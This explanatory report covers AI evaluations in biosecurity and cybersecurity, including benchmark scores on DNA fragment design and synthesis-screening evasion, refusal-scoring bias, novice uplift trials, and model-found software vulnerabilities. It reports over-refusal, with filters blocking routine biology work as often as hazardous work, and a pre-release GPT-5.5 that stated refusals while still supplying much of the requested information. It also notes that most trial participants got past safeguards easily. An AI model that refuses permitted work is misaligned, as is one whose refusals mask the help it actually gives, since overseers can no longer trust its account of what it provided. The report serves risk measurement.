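| | Fragment Design | Screening Evasion | Liquid Handling Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 39% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 71% (52% refused) | – (90% refused) | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% (50% refused) | – (all refused) | 100% |
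| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% (58% refused) | – (all refused) | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% (28% refused) | – (all refused) | 73% (10% refused) |
| Qwen3.5 | 76% | 57% | 57% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 75% | 44% | 73% |
| Specialists (average) | 33% | 22% | 20% |

Models did worst on Screening Evasion. The four models with usable scores on all three tasks averaged 85% on Fragment Design, 70% on the robot task and 55% on Screening Evasion. Liu and colleagues attribute the weaker performance on Screening Evasion to the need for novel reasoning, since no published protocol exists for it, whereas the other two tasks draw on well-documented methods. Some of the gap may simply be because Screening Evasion includes most of the requirements of Fragment Design and adds others, which gives an agent more opportunities to fail.

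Liu and colleagues report that all the models outperformed the median specialist on all three tasks, although three models refused every attempt at Screening Evasion. The specialists had at least two years of Python programming experience and either a PhD in a relevant field or equivalent industry experience. They spent 175 hours on the tasks in total, with a limit of five hours per task.

Beating the median specialist on Fragment Design means very little, because any model that made some progress on the task would have done so. The models' published percentiles imply that one of the twelve specialists scored 100% and four scored about 75%. Those five scores account for the group's whole average of 33%, so the other seven specialists must have scored close to zero.

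These low scores probably reflect programming skill more than knowledge of biology. Liu and colleagues note that a biologist would normally design DNA fragments with a dedicated tool or by hand, whereas the test required a Python script. Some specialists made coding errors, and they received no feedback between tasks. However, their instructions contained more hints than the models' did.

The emphasis on code also affects the comparison with general capability. If models can complete most of a biology task by writing programs, their scores should rise with their programming skill, and progress in biology could appear to keep pace with progress in software even if models got no better at interpreting experiments. Liu and colleagues consider the reliance on coding the most important limitation of the benchmark's coverage.

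Work in a real laboratory supports the robot results. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write code for a robot from the manufacturer's instructions, details of the samples and webcam photographs of the equipment. A human assistant loaded the code and passed any error messages back to the model, but did not correct the code. Sequencing confirmed that the robot joined the DNA correctly in all three experiments. The model did better than it had in simulation, perhaps because it had not always checked its work there, while in the laboratory the assistant kept returning errors until the code ran.

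ABLE, another SecureBio benchmark, has nine tasks in which an agent uses specialised biological AI models to design proteins. One task is to plan the whole workflow, and the other eight cover individual steps. SecureBio has expert baselines for only three tasks. AISI has also tested agents on designing plasmids, small rings of DNA that carry genes into cells. It reported in 2025 that models with search or code tools could increasingly produce feasible designs.

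An expert baseline no longer helps once models exceed it. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* calls it a pressing problem to measure models that surpass every human expert. ReproBAIT, a third SecureBio agent test, instead compares agents' work with the published performance of biological AI tools. The agent reads a scientific paper about a tool and has to rebuild the tool independently. On average, GPT-5.6 Sol's versions achieved 82% of the original tools' published performance.

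### Two ways to score a refusal

Many developers train models to refuse dangerous biology requests, or use a filter to block the requests before they reach the model. Testers then have to decide whether to count a refused question as wrong or exclude it from the score. A score computed only on the questions a model answered is called refusal-corrected.

In a hypothetical test with 70 routine questions and 30 sensitive ones, an older model answers everything and gets 40 routine and 10 sensitive questions right. A newer model could get 50 routine and 15 sensitive questions right, but it refuses all the sensitive ones.

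| Scoring rule | Older model | Newer model | Apparent gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals (true skill) | 50/100 = 50% | 65/100 = 65% | 0.62 |
| Refusals count as failures | 50/100 = 50% | 50/100 = 50% | 0 |
| Refusals dropped | 50/100 = 50% | 50/70 = 71% | 0.92 |

Counting refusals as failures makes the newer model appear to have made no progress. Its improvement appears 50% larger than it really was if refusals are excluded, because the model refused questions it found harder.

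The bias can also go the other way. Suppose the newer model would get 25 of the 30 sensitive questions right but only 40 of the 70 routine ones. Its true score is again 65%, but its refusal-corrected score is 40/70, or 57%. Dropping refusals gives a fair estimate only if the refused questions are about as hard for the model as the rest. Counting refusals as failures understates the model's skill unless it would have got all the refused questions wrong.

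Testers can compare both models on the 70 questions they both answered. In the table's example, the scores are then 57% and 71%, a gain of 0.63, which is very close to the true gain. However, this comparison excludes the sensitive questions, which matter most for misuse. If the newer model's skill had jumped only on those questions, the comparison would not show it.

### What refusals do to real trends

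Two older models, Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) and GPT-5.4, had higher refusal-corrected scores than the pre-release GPT-5.5 on the HPCT, SecureBio's test about human pathogens. Opus 4 refused over 90% of the test, and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. Opus 4 probably scored higher because the few questions it answered were unusually easy for it, not because models had made no progress on pathogen questions in almost a year. Its score is also imprecise because it answered so few questions. If a model answers 10 of 100 questions and gets about two thirds of them right, the score has a standard error of about 15 points.

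A refusal rate of 35% still leaves a model's capability very uncertain. If a model refuses 35 of 100 questions and gets 65% of the others right, it scores about 42%. Without refusals, it could have scored anywhere between 42% and 77%. In log-odds, that range is more than four times as large as the gain on the VCT from o3 to GPT-5.5.

The scoring rule can reverse the order of models. GPT-5.5 ranks behind all three earlier OpenAI models in this table on SecureBio's refusal-corrected scores for World Class Biology. The last column is derived from the other two.

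| Model | Refused | Refusals dropped | Refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | about 16% | 56.2% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | about 16% | 63.2% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 | about 16% | 57.2% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | 4.9% | 53.2% | 51% |

If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.5 moves ahead of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 refused less often, probably in part because it was tested without OpenAI's biological content filter.

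On ABC-Bench's Fragment Design task, which involves dividing a DNA sequence, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 96% and never refused. The newer Sonnet 4.6 refused on half of its attempts and scored 70% on the rest, which would be 35% overall if refusals counted as failures. On the task of programming a laboratory robot, where neither model refused, the score rose from 51% to 100%. Given that improvement, Sonnet 4.6 is probably not much worse than Sonnet 4 at dividing a DNA sequence.

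The models that refused every attempt at Screening Evasion came from Anthropic and OpenAI. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the best available score, 78%, so a trend on this task reflects the models whose developers restrict them least. The models that refused could be more or less skilled at the task.

Safeguards also change after release. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes repeated tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro over about three months. The model's refusals of high-risk prompts rose by almost 30% because Google had added a filter, but it remained as willing to answer benign prompts. Better targeting is good for safety, but it removes mainly the sensitive questions from a capability score. Tests of the same model a few weeks apart could therefore give different results.

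Other safeguards are less precise, so there is no simple way to correct for refusals. In July 2026, researchers tested 16 combinations of models and agent software on biology work. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on tasks with a hidden hazard. Many combinations refused routine work at least as often as hazardous work. Most refusals came from companies' filters and occurred before the model started reasoning about the task.

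A model may refuse a request and still provide at least part of the answer. On ABLE, the pre-release GPT-5.5 often declined a request and offered a harmless alternative, then provided information that met many of the original criteria. In the planning task, it included a refusal statement in every run, yet its raw score was above zero. It has no refusal-corrected score for that task because SecureBio drops every run that contains such a statement. On Screening Evasion, the same model at least partly refused 23% of attempts but usually still submitted a partly correct answer. To estimate misuse, testers should score the information a model provides, even when it also states a refusal.

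To measure capability, testers can ask developers for a version without safeguards. Switching off a filter does not always prevent refusals, since GPT-5.5 still refused many ABLE tasks without one. In security, AISI tested OpenAI's models on its hardest simulated network with their safeguards disabled. If biology tests use models with safeguards and count refusals as failures, biology will seem to fall behind security whenever developers tighten those safeguards. Refusals do not explain the VCT's slow rise, because GPT-5.5 did not refuse any of its questions.

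## Trials of whether models help people do biology

The biology tests described so far score a model working alone, but misuse involves a person, who has to ask the right question, understand the answer, notice when it is wrong and do the physical work. That person could also use a search engine instead of a model. An uplift trial accounts for this by setting two groups the same task, giving one group a model and the other only other resources, usually the internet. The uplift is the difference between their results. If researchers assign people to the groups at random, any difference in ability between the groups is due to chance.

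### What decides the result

The choice of participants matters because novices have the most to learn from a model but may not notice its mistakes, while experts need less advice and are able to judge it. Nearly all the larger trials have studied novices. METR (2026), a post by a co-author of one laboratory trial, predicts that trials with experts will be much harder to run. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, and success at new research is harder to define than success at an established procedure.

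The result also depends on what the control group is allowed to use. In one task of *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study discussed below, both groups received the published paper describing the method they needed. The group without models scored 58% and the group with them scored 53%. The researchers suspect that providing the paper removed much of the models' advantage, which would have come from finding the right literature.

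Trials can measure a written plan or a finished product, and they may or may not give credit for partial progress. Their results apply to the models that people used at the time. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes two early trials that found little benefit from using a model. In OpenAI's trial, 100 participants did at most slightly better with GPT-4 than with the internet alone, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. RAND found no significant difference in viability between attack plans that people wrote with a model and those they wrote without one. Both trials predate reasoning models, so they are weak evidence of how much those models help.

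### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of physical laboratory work, which ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone received four hours of training in how to use language models, then had 39 four-hour sessions.

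The tasks modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a virus that cannot replicate by itself. Three formed the core sequence: keeping human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA into a plasmid (molecular cloning) and producing the virus in cells. Participants received an objective for each task but no protocol, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

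Participants could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. The safety filters were off, so they could not have affected the result by blocking requests.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, an account by the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the rates for each task:

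| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences reached statistical significance. Cell culture came closest (P = 0.059), and people with models finished it about six days sooner. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of those without (P = 0.025). This result is suggestive, but it is one of several comparisons and excludes everyone who dropped out, so the two groups may no longer be alike.

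Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps. The model group had a higher completion rate on every step except the final step of cloning. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones. A few more people starting a task can therefore put one group ahead at every step of it.

Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that access to an AI model multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helps at all. They chose this analysis after the trial, so a later trial would have to confirm the estimate.

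*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reported a smaller, earlier pilot that used the same approach. Employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience were asked to get bacteria to produce a small protein, using either a reasoning model or only the internet. The pilot had ten participants, so it could have detected only a very large effect.

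### Four completions against five

Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants before the trial by assuming completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. So few people finished that the trial lost most of its power to detect a difference. The observed rates of 5.2% and 6.6% are therefore not evidence that models don't help.

If models doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, the completion rate would rise from 6.6% to 12.4%, and the expected number of completions in the model group would be nine or ten instead of five. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size would find a significant difference only 36% of the time in that case, so a null result was likely even if models had that effect. If models tripled the odds, the trial would find a significant difference 73% of the time. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs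 from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting completions by three quarters or more than doubling them.

Results on the individual tasks show that the count depended on a few people. About 14 people in the model group produced the virus and about 12 finished the cloning, but only four did both. In the internet group, about nine produced the virus and 14 finished the cloning, and five did both. The internet group finished ahead because its successes on the two tasks happened to overlap slightly more. If two more people in the model group had done both, the order would have reversed.

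The trial cannot show whether models helped, but it is much better evidence about how well novices do with a model. Before the results were known, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts). The median prediction was that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with models. A rate of 27% would have meant 21 completions among the 77 novices who had models, but there were four. That result is compatible with a true rate of at most about 13%, so the trial rules out the median prediction for novices with models.

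Virologists were furthest off, with median predictions of 30% and 40%. They overestimated how much novices could do both with and without a model. Superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%.

Repeating the trial with the same tasks would require about 300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Giving participants more time might be cheaper, since more of them would finish.

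### What held the novices back

One explanation for the low completion rates is that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, which a chatbot can't convey in text. Some evidence supports this, since both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells without contaminating them. People with models became less confident between the second week and the eighth that the models were helping, while people without them increasingly believed that a model would have helped.

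But manual skill alone does not explain the pattern across tasks. More than half of the internet-only novices managed cell culture, far more than expected, even though it depends heavily on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Cloning, which begins with choosing the right DNA fragments and reagents on paper, went much worse. Models often suggested incorrect sequences and reagents. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without them, but the two groups' requests were correct about equally often. Hong and colleagues had selected these models partly for their high scores on cloning questions.

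Joe Torres, who co-authored the trial, says in *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (Hindustan Times) that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, recommending the correct fragments and assembly method where a mid-2025 model had recommended the wrong ones.

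If bad advice was the main obstacle, people using newer models should do better. But accurate advice is not enough, because a novice still has to ask for it and carry it out. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of SecureBio, argues that inexperience offers little protection against misuse, because the simplest route requires only basic laboratory skills. The cell culture result partly supports this. However, success rates for the cloning and virus tasks were below 20% in both groups, which shows that most beginners can still fail at basic procedures even with eight weeks to try.

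Participants sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day. Forty percent never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment could help a model diagnose it. Participants who used the models more were not significantly more successful at cell culture, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect.

### Larger effects on paper

Novices gain much more from models when the whole task can be done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a February 2026 study by Scale AI and SecureBio, had 57 novices work on eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest task. When working with models, they could combine several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Ten novices without science backgrounds answered the written questions, alternating between using models and not. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program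 in Python. Each typically did one long design or programming task, either with models or without.

Adjusted for differences between tasks and people, accuracy was about 5% without models and over 17% with them. The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. The ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.5.

The table shows scores on the three SecureBio tests in which people select every correct statement:

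| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology (VCT) | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human pathogens (HPCT) | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular biology (MBCT) | – | 25.3% | 32.5% |

Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert baseline. The comparison favours the novices, because they had up to an hour and a half per question on these tests and the experts had 15 to 30 minutes. But novices without models had just as long and did far worse than the experts, so the extra time alone doesn't explain the result.

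Models working alone often did better still. On the molecular biology test they scored 49%, almost twice as much as novices using models, and on LAB-Bench they scored 61%, compared with the novices' 42%. The novices seem to have lost accuracy by overruling correct answers or asking the wrong questions. People who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. On Humanity's Last Exam, however, novices using models scored 28%, while the best model alone scored 21%. A few participants had found that test's questions online, which may have inflated their scores.

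Among the programming tasks, the average score on Fragment Design rose from 17% to 78%, but everyone in both groups scored zero on Screening Evasion. The benefit of a model therefore depends heavily on the task, so an average over eight benchmarks depends on which eight the researchers chose.

About 90% of the participants with models showed no difficulty getting past the safeguards. Developers have since tightened their filters, so novices might now get less help from the same kinds of questions.

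AISI found an effect of similar size for written protocols. Non-experts with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* describes this as "almost five times more likely", which is roughly right only if few people succeed without a model. If 10% of the internet group succeeded, an odds ratio of 4.7 means 34% of the model group did, which is 3.4 times the rate. If 40% of the internet group succeeded, 76% of the model group did, which is 1.9 times the rate. AISI gives no success rates alongside the ratio.

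AISI also reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks when they had a model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. It has published no figures and no comparison with people who had only the internet, so the statement isn't evidence of uplift. More use may go with more success because persistent people both ask more questions and finish more experiments. The larger trial in Massachusetts found no clear link between model use and success.

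### From the page to the bench

The trials measured different things, which makes their results easier to reconcile than they first appear.

| Trial | Task | Models | Effect of access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 100 people | planning | GPT-4 | small at most, not significant |
| Scale AI and SecureBio, 57 novices | computer-based biology | 2025 models | odds multiplied by 4.2 (2.6–6.9) |
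| AISI, non-experts | writing a protocol | frontier models up to October 2025 | odds multiplied by 4.7 (2.8–7.9) |
| Hong and colleagues, 153 novices | laboratory work | mid-2025 models | success rate multiplied by 1.4 (0.7–2.6) |

The last row uses a different scale, which exaggerates the gap. Since 55% of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, help could not have multiplied that rate by more than 1.8, whereas odds have no such limit. Converted to odds ratios, the effects on the five laboratory tasks range from 0.9 for cloning to 1.8 for cell culture, still well below the ratios for written work. The cell culture estimate has an interval of about 0.9 to 3.4, which overlaps with the intervals for both written trials, so a smaller effect on laboratory work is likely but not certain.

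Time may explain part of the difference. A novice without a model who writes a bad protocol fails a written test, but in a laboratory they can find a better one the following week. Suppose that 30% of the internet group start with a feasible protocol, and that models multiply the odds by 4.7. Then 67% of the model group start with one, which is 2.2 times the internet group's rate. If everyone can replace a bad protocol up to four times, with the same chance of success as on the first attempt, 83% of the internet group and nearly all of the model group end up with a feasible one, and the ratio falls to 1.2. Hong and colleagues allowed unlimited attempts, so help that mainly saves time would have had a much smaller effect on their final count than on a written test.

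Physical work adds failures that a protocol cannot prevent. But even the laboratory trial left out obstacles that an attacker would face. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one project.

This gap between test and practice is smaller in security, because the real work also takes place on a computer. A model that scores highly in security is therefore closer to enabling a usable attack than one that scores equally highly in biology, even if models improve at the same speed in both. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial that RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026, in which 157 people attempted security challenges. The trial focused on attackers less skilled than expert researchers.

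### Old models by the time of the result

A team of four spent more than a year preparing and running the laboratory trial. According to METR's post, four new frontier models came out during the trial's eight weeks. Participants received two of them. GPT-5 became available to them on 7 August, with about two weeks left, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, with less than a week left. The result therefore mostly applies to o3 and other models from the first half of 2025.

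Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, ten months after o3's release. By then the general trend on the ECI was about 10 points above o3's score, and the highest scores have risen further since. No one has yet reported results from a trial with laboratory work for the models behind those later gains.

A single laboratory trial also cannot show how fast uplift is growing. Comparing its result with the null findings of the GPT-4 era doesn't help, because participants in those trials did written tasks. To measure growth, researchers would have to repeat the same tasks with newer models, or give different groups in one trial models of different ages. According to METR, adding another model is straightforward once participants have been recruited, since most of the costs are fixed.

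The Massachusetts trial cost $1.9 million. METR estimates that two benchmarks, the VCT and LAB-Bench, cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million. It considers the shortage of people who can run trials a larger obstacle than cost. METR proposes a trial about every six months to check whether benchmark scores still predict what people can do, while developers keep testing each new model with benchmarks. The proposal assumes that developers can tighten safeguards after release if a trial finds a problem, which they can't do with open-weight models.

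For 2026 models there are only partial substitutes for such trials. In its evaluation of Mythos Preview, Anthropic had biologists with PhDs write plans for catastrophic scenarios. They scored 0.64 out of 1 with a model and 0.37 with the internet alone, and none of the plans was fully viable. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) observed ten biologists who used Claude Science, an Anthropic research tool, on their own data. Six worked with Claude Opus 5, three with Opus 4.8 and one with both. The study had no control group, so it cannot measure how much the models helped.

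After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected little change. Their median prediction was that 7% of novices using models would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They made these forecasts before the transcript analysis showed how often the 2025 models had given bad advice and how much that advice had improved. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the result. They said it would rise to 0.7% if a repeat found that 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without.

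## Vulnerabilities found in real software

Security researchers can test models on real tasks by having them search widely used programs for unreported flaws, whereas biology trials have to use harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. Models have found thousands of these flaws. The solution to a flaw nobody knew about can't have been in a model's training data, so these finds are good evidence that high benchmark scores reflect more than memorised answers.

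The number of vulnerabilities found in real software is an unreliable measure of how fast models are improving, because it depends on how much people spend on looking. The number made public also depends on how quickly people can check and repair the flaws.

### From a suspected flaw to a public record

A model that searches code flags suspected vulnerabilities. Someone then has to reproduce each one, check that an attacker could reach it and judge how serious it is. If the flaw is real, the finder reports it privately to the software's maintainers, who write and release a patch.

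Many confirmed flaws also get an entry, called a CVE, in the public catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. According to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), the software's vendor or an outside research organisation typically assigns the CVE. Severity scores run from 0 to 10, with 7.0 to 8.9 counting as high and 9.0 or more as critical.

Vulnerabilities enter the catalogue months after they are discovered. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), finders by convention publish a vulnerability 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch is released if the patch comes out within those 90 days. A flaw that a model found in mid-April may therefore enter the catalogue in mid-July, so a jump in July's count does not mean that models improved that month.

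CVEs also don't correspond exactly to flaws. Some maintainers release fixes without announcing them, so a flaw may have no CVE, and one of Anthropic's findings in the FreeBSD operating system has two. The Linux project began assigning its own CVEs in February 2024 and gave them to thousands of routine bug fixes, which raised the totals for 2024 and 2025.

### Finds before Mythos Preview

Google's Big Sleep project reported a previously unknown flaw in the SQLite database in late 2024. In August 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which automated systems searched open-source programs. The systems found 54 vulnerabilities in 54 million lines of code within four hours, according to The Machine Herald (2026), a news site written by AI models. Because the organisers had planted flaws in the code to score the entries, this result doesn't show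 how many unknown flaws the systems could find.

The startup AISLE has searched live software for vulnerabilities since mid-2025. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by its founder Stanislav Fort, reports over 180 externally validated CVEs in more than 30 projects, including 15 in the encryption library OpenSSL, one of them critical, and 5 in the data transfer tool curl. The company found all 12 flaws addressed in one OpenSSL security release. AISLE sells this kind of work, so it has an interest in the comparison with Anthropic, but its CVEs are public. The CVEs don't show how many of AISLE's reports maintainers rejected.

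AISLE used models from several companies. Anthropic began its own searches with Claude Opus 4.6, and *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 500 previously unknown flaws in well-tested open-source software. The same model found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025. These findings came before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

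### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview to secure their own software, and offered up to $100 million in usage credits. By 22 May, Anthropic and these partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they considered high or critical in severity. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and thought the model's false positive rate was lower than that of human testers. Several partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

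Most of these findings are still private, so outsiders can't check them. Anthropic's own searches of open-source software are better documented. In the table, the May figures for reports and patches come from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, and the November figures come from the dashboard where Anthropic (2026) tracks its findings.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
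| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Candidates that people reviewed | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Share of these judged real | 90.6% | 94.2% |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The columns aren't strictly comparable. The May reviews covered only candidates that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, while the November figures cover all severities and include vulnerabilities found by other Claude models.

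The 94.2% rate is also less impressive than it sounds, since Anthropic counts a finding as real even if someone else had already reported it, or if the maintainers are unlikely to fix it because attackers can't normally reach the code. The rate also doesn't cover 3,225 of the 5,087 reports, which went straight to maintainers without an independent check.

Claude models tend to overrate severity. Reviewers agreed with Mythos Preview's high or critical rating for 62.4% of the 1,752 candidates. About five months into the project, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Claude's ratings with the maintainers' for findings that had both. Claude had rated 91.5% of these findings high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%, so the maintainers agreed with at most 56% of Claude's high or critical ratings. If the partners' total of 10,000 relied on Claude's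 ratings, the true number would be closer to 6,000.

Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also questions the share of real findings. Anthropic's public ledger then contained 2,736 findings, of which Anthropic had withdrawn 245 and maintainers had fixed only 202. But withdrawals will come before fixes, because a flaw takes programming to fix and a report can be withdrawn with a message. The withdrawn findings made up 9% of the ledger, which is roughly consistent with Anthropic's claim at the time that 91.4% of findings were real. The withdrawn share could still rise, because most of the reports were unresolved.

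His other complaint, that the dashboard claimed 421 patches when the ledger showed 202, is harder to answer. The security expert Bruce Schneier raises similar doubts in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, where he calls the small number of patches suspicious and objects that Anthropic withholds the details. The ledger partly addresses this objection because it includes a digital fingerprint of each finding, which anyone can check against the details when Anthropic reveals them.

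### The rise in published vulnerabilities

CVE counts are independent of Anthropic's own records. Epoch AI counted high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 major organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Linux and Mozilla. The count exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May. In a later update, Epoch AI reported a monthly count of about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. The July count was about five times the highest monthly count before Mythos Preview, which was about 490.

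Epoch's monthly data for all organisations show a slower rise at first. The table adds up high and critical CVEs.

| Month | High and critical CVEs | Compared with the 2025 average |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 average | 1,634 | 1.0 |
| February 2026 | 1,905 | 1.2 |
| March 2026 | 2,926 | 1.8 |
| April 2026 | 2,561 | 1.6 |
| May 2026 | 3,247 | 2.0 |
| July 2026 | 5,422 | 3.3 |
| October 2026 | 8,491 | 5.2 |

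In May, the CVE count was 99% above the 2025 average across all organisations, compared with 262% above baseline for the 21. This fits the idea that large organisations with early access to frontier models drove the first part of the rise. The additional CVEs don't seem to be mostly minor. CVEs rated high or critical made up 41% of the total in 2025 and 50% in October 2026, although many of these ratings come from the vendors themselves.

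However, the count had already jumped in March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and was higher then than in April. Epoch points out that Anthropic had been using the model to find bugs before the announcement, which may explain some of the March increase. Other people were also searching more. According to Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026), the number of vulnerabilities reported across GitHub, where programmers share code, quadrupled in the first three months of 2026 compared with the 90 days before. The number of people reporting them more than doubled, while the average number of reports per person less than doubled.

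CVE counts have also been growing for years. Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm* reports that submissions to the US vulnerability database increased by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Monthly counts can mislead because large vendors release many fixes at once. *Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026* (Ullrich, 2026) counted 622 vulnerabilities in Microsoft's July release, and *Microsoft Patch Tuesday August 2026* (Marinho, 2026) counted 418 in the August release. Each release included 62 critical vulnerabilities.

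### Better models or more searching?

The number of flaws found equals the money spent on searching multiplied by the number of flaws found per dollar:

F = B × y

CVE counts alone can't separate the effect of a better model, which raises the yield per dollar, from that of a larger programme, which raises spending. If publication roughly follows discovery, vulnerability discoveries for the 21 organisations in May were 3.6 times the baseline. Spending would have had to rise to 1.8 times the baseline to produce this if Mythos Preview had doubled the yield per dollar, or to 3.6 times if it had not improved the yield at all. With up to $100 million in credits, both increases are plausible. Spending kept growing as OpenAI launched a similar programme in May and about 150 more organisations later joined Glasswing.

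Two models searched Firefox within months of each other, which allows a closer comparison. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Mozilla's announcement that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of Mythos Preview. That is about 12 times the 22 that Opus 4.6 had found. The increase is more impressive because Opus 4.6 searched first and had presumably already found some of the easiest ones.

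But nobody held the effort constant between the two searches. The Firefox team had been working with frontier models since February and must have become better at it. If the second search used 12 times as much computation as the first, the older model might have found a similar number given the same amount. Extra computation is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since searches usually yield less and less as they continue, but it could explain a large part.

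According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Mozilla had not seen any bugs from the model that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Mythos Preview apparently did not discover new types of flaw. But elite researchers are scarce, and a company can run many copies of a model at once, so a model that only matches them can still greatly increase the number of flaws found.

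### What small models can find

Fort's tests are the main evidence that Mythos Preview was unnecessary for many of these finds. He took vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the relevant code and gave it to eight small or cheap models. All eight found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that let attackers take over a machine through its file-sharing service. Only one fully explained a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system.

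The models in this test didn't have to search for the vulnerable code, because Fort gave it to them. They were also bad at recognising safe code. After a reader raised the issue, Fort gave six models the FreeBSD function before and after its repair, three times each. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the old version, but also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired version. A model that calls nearly all code vulnerable would do well on the old version but be useless in practice.

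AISLE then built a simple scanner, which Fort describes in *System Over Model*. It has a cheap model examine each file separately, then asks it several times to double-check its findings. Three models were used in both tests. On the isolated function, they had found the flaw in nine of nine runs and raised four false alarms in nine runs. With the scanner, which gave them the entire file, they found it in six of nine runs and raised one false alarm. Double-checking thus reduced false alarms, though the models missed the flaw more often.

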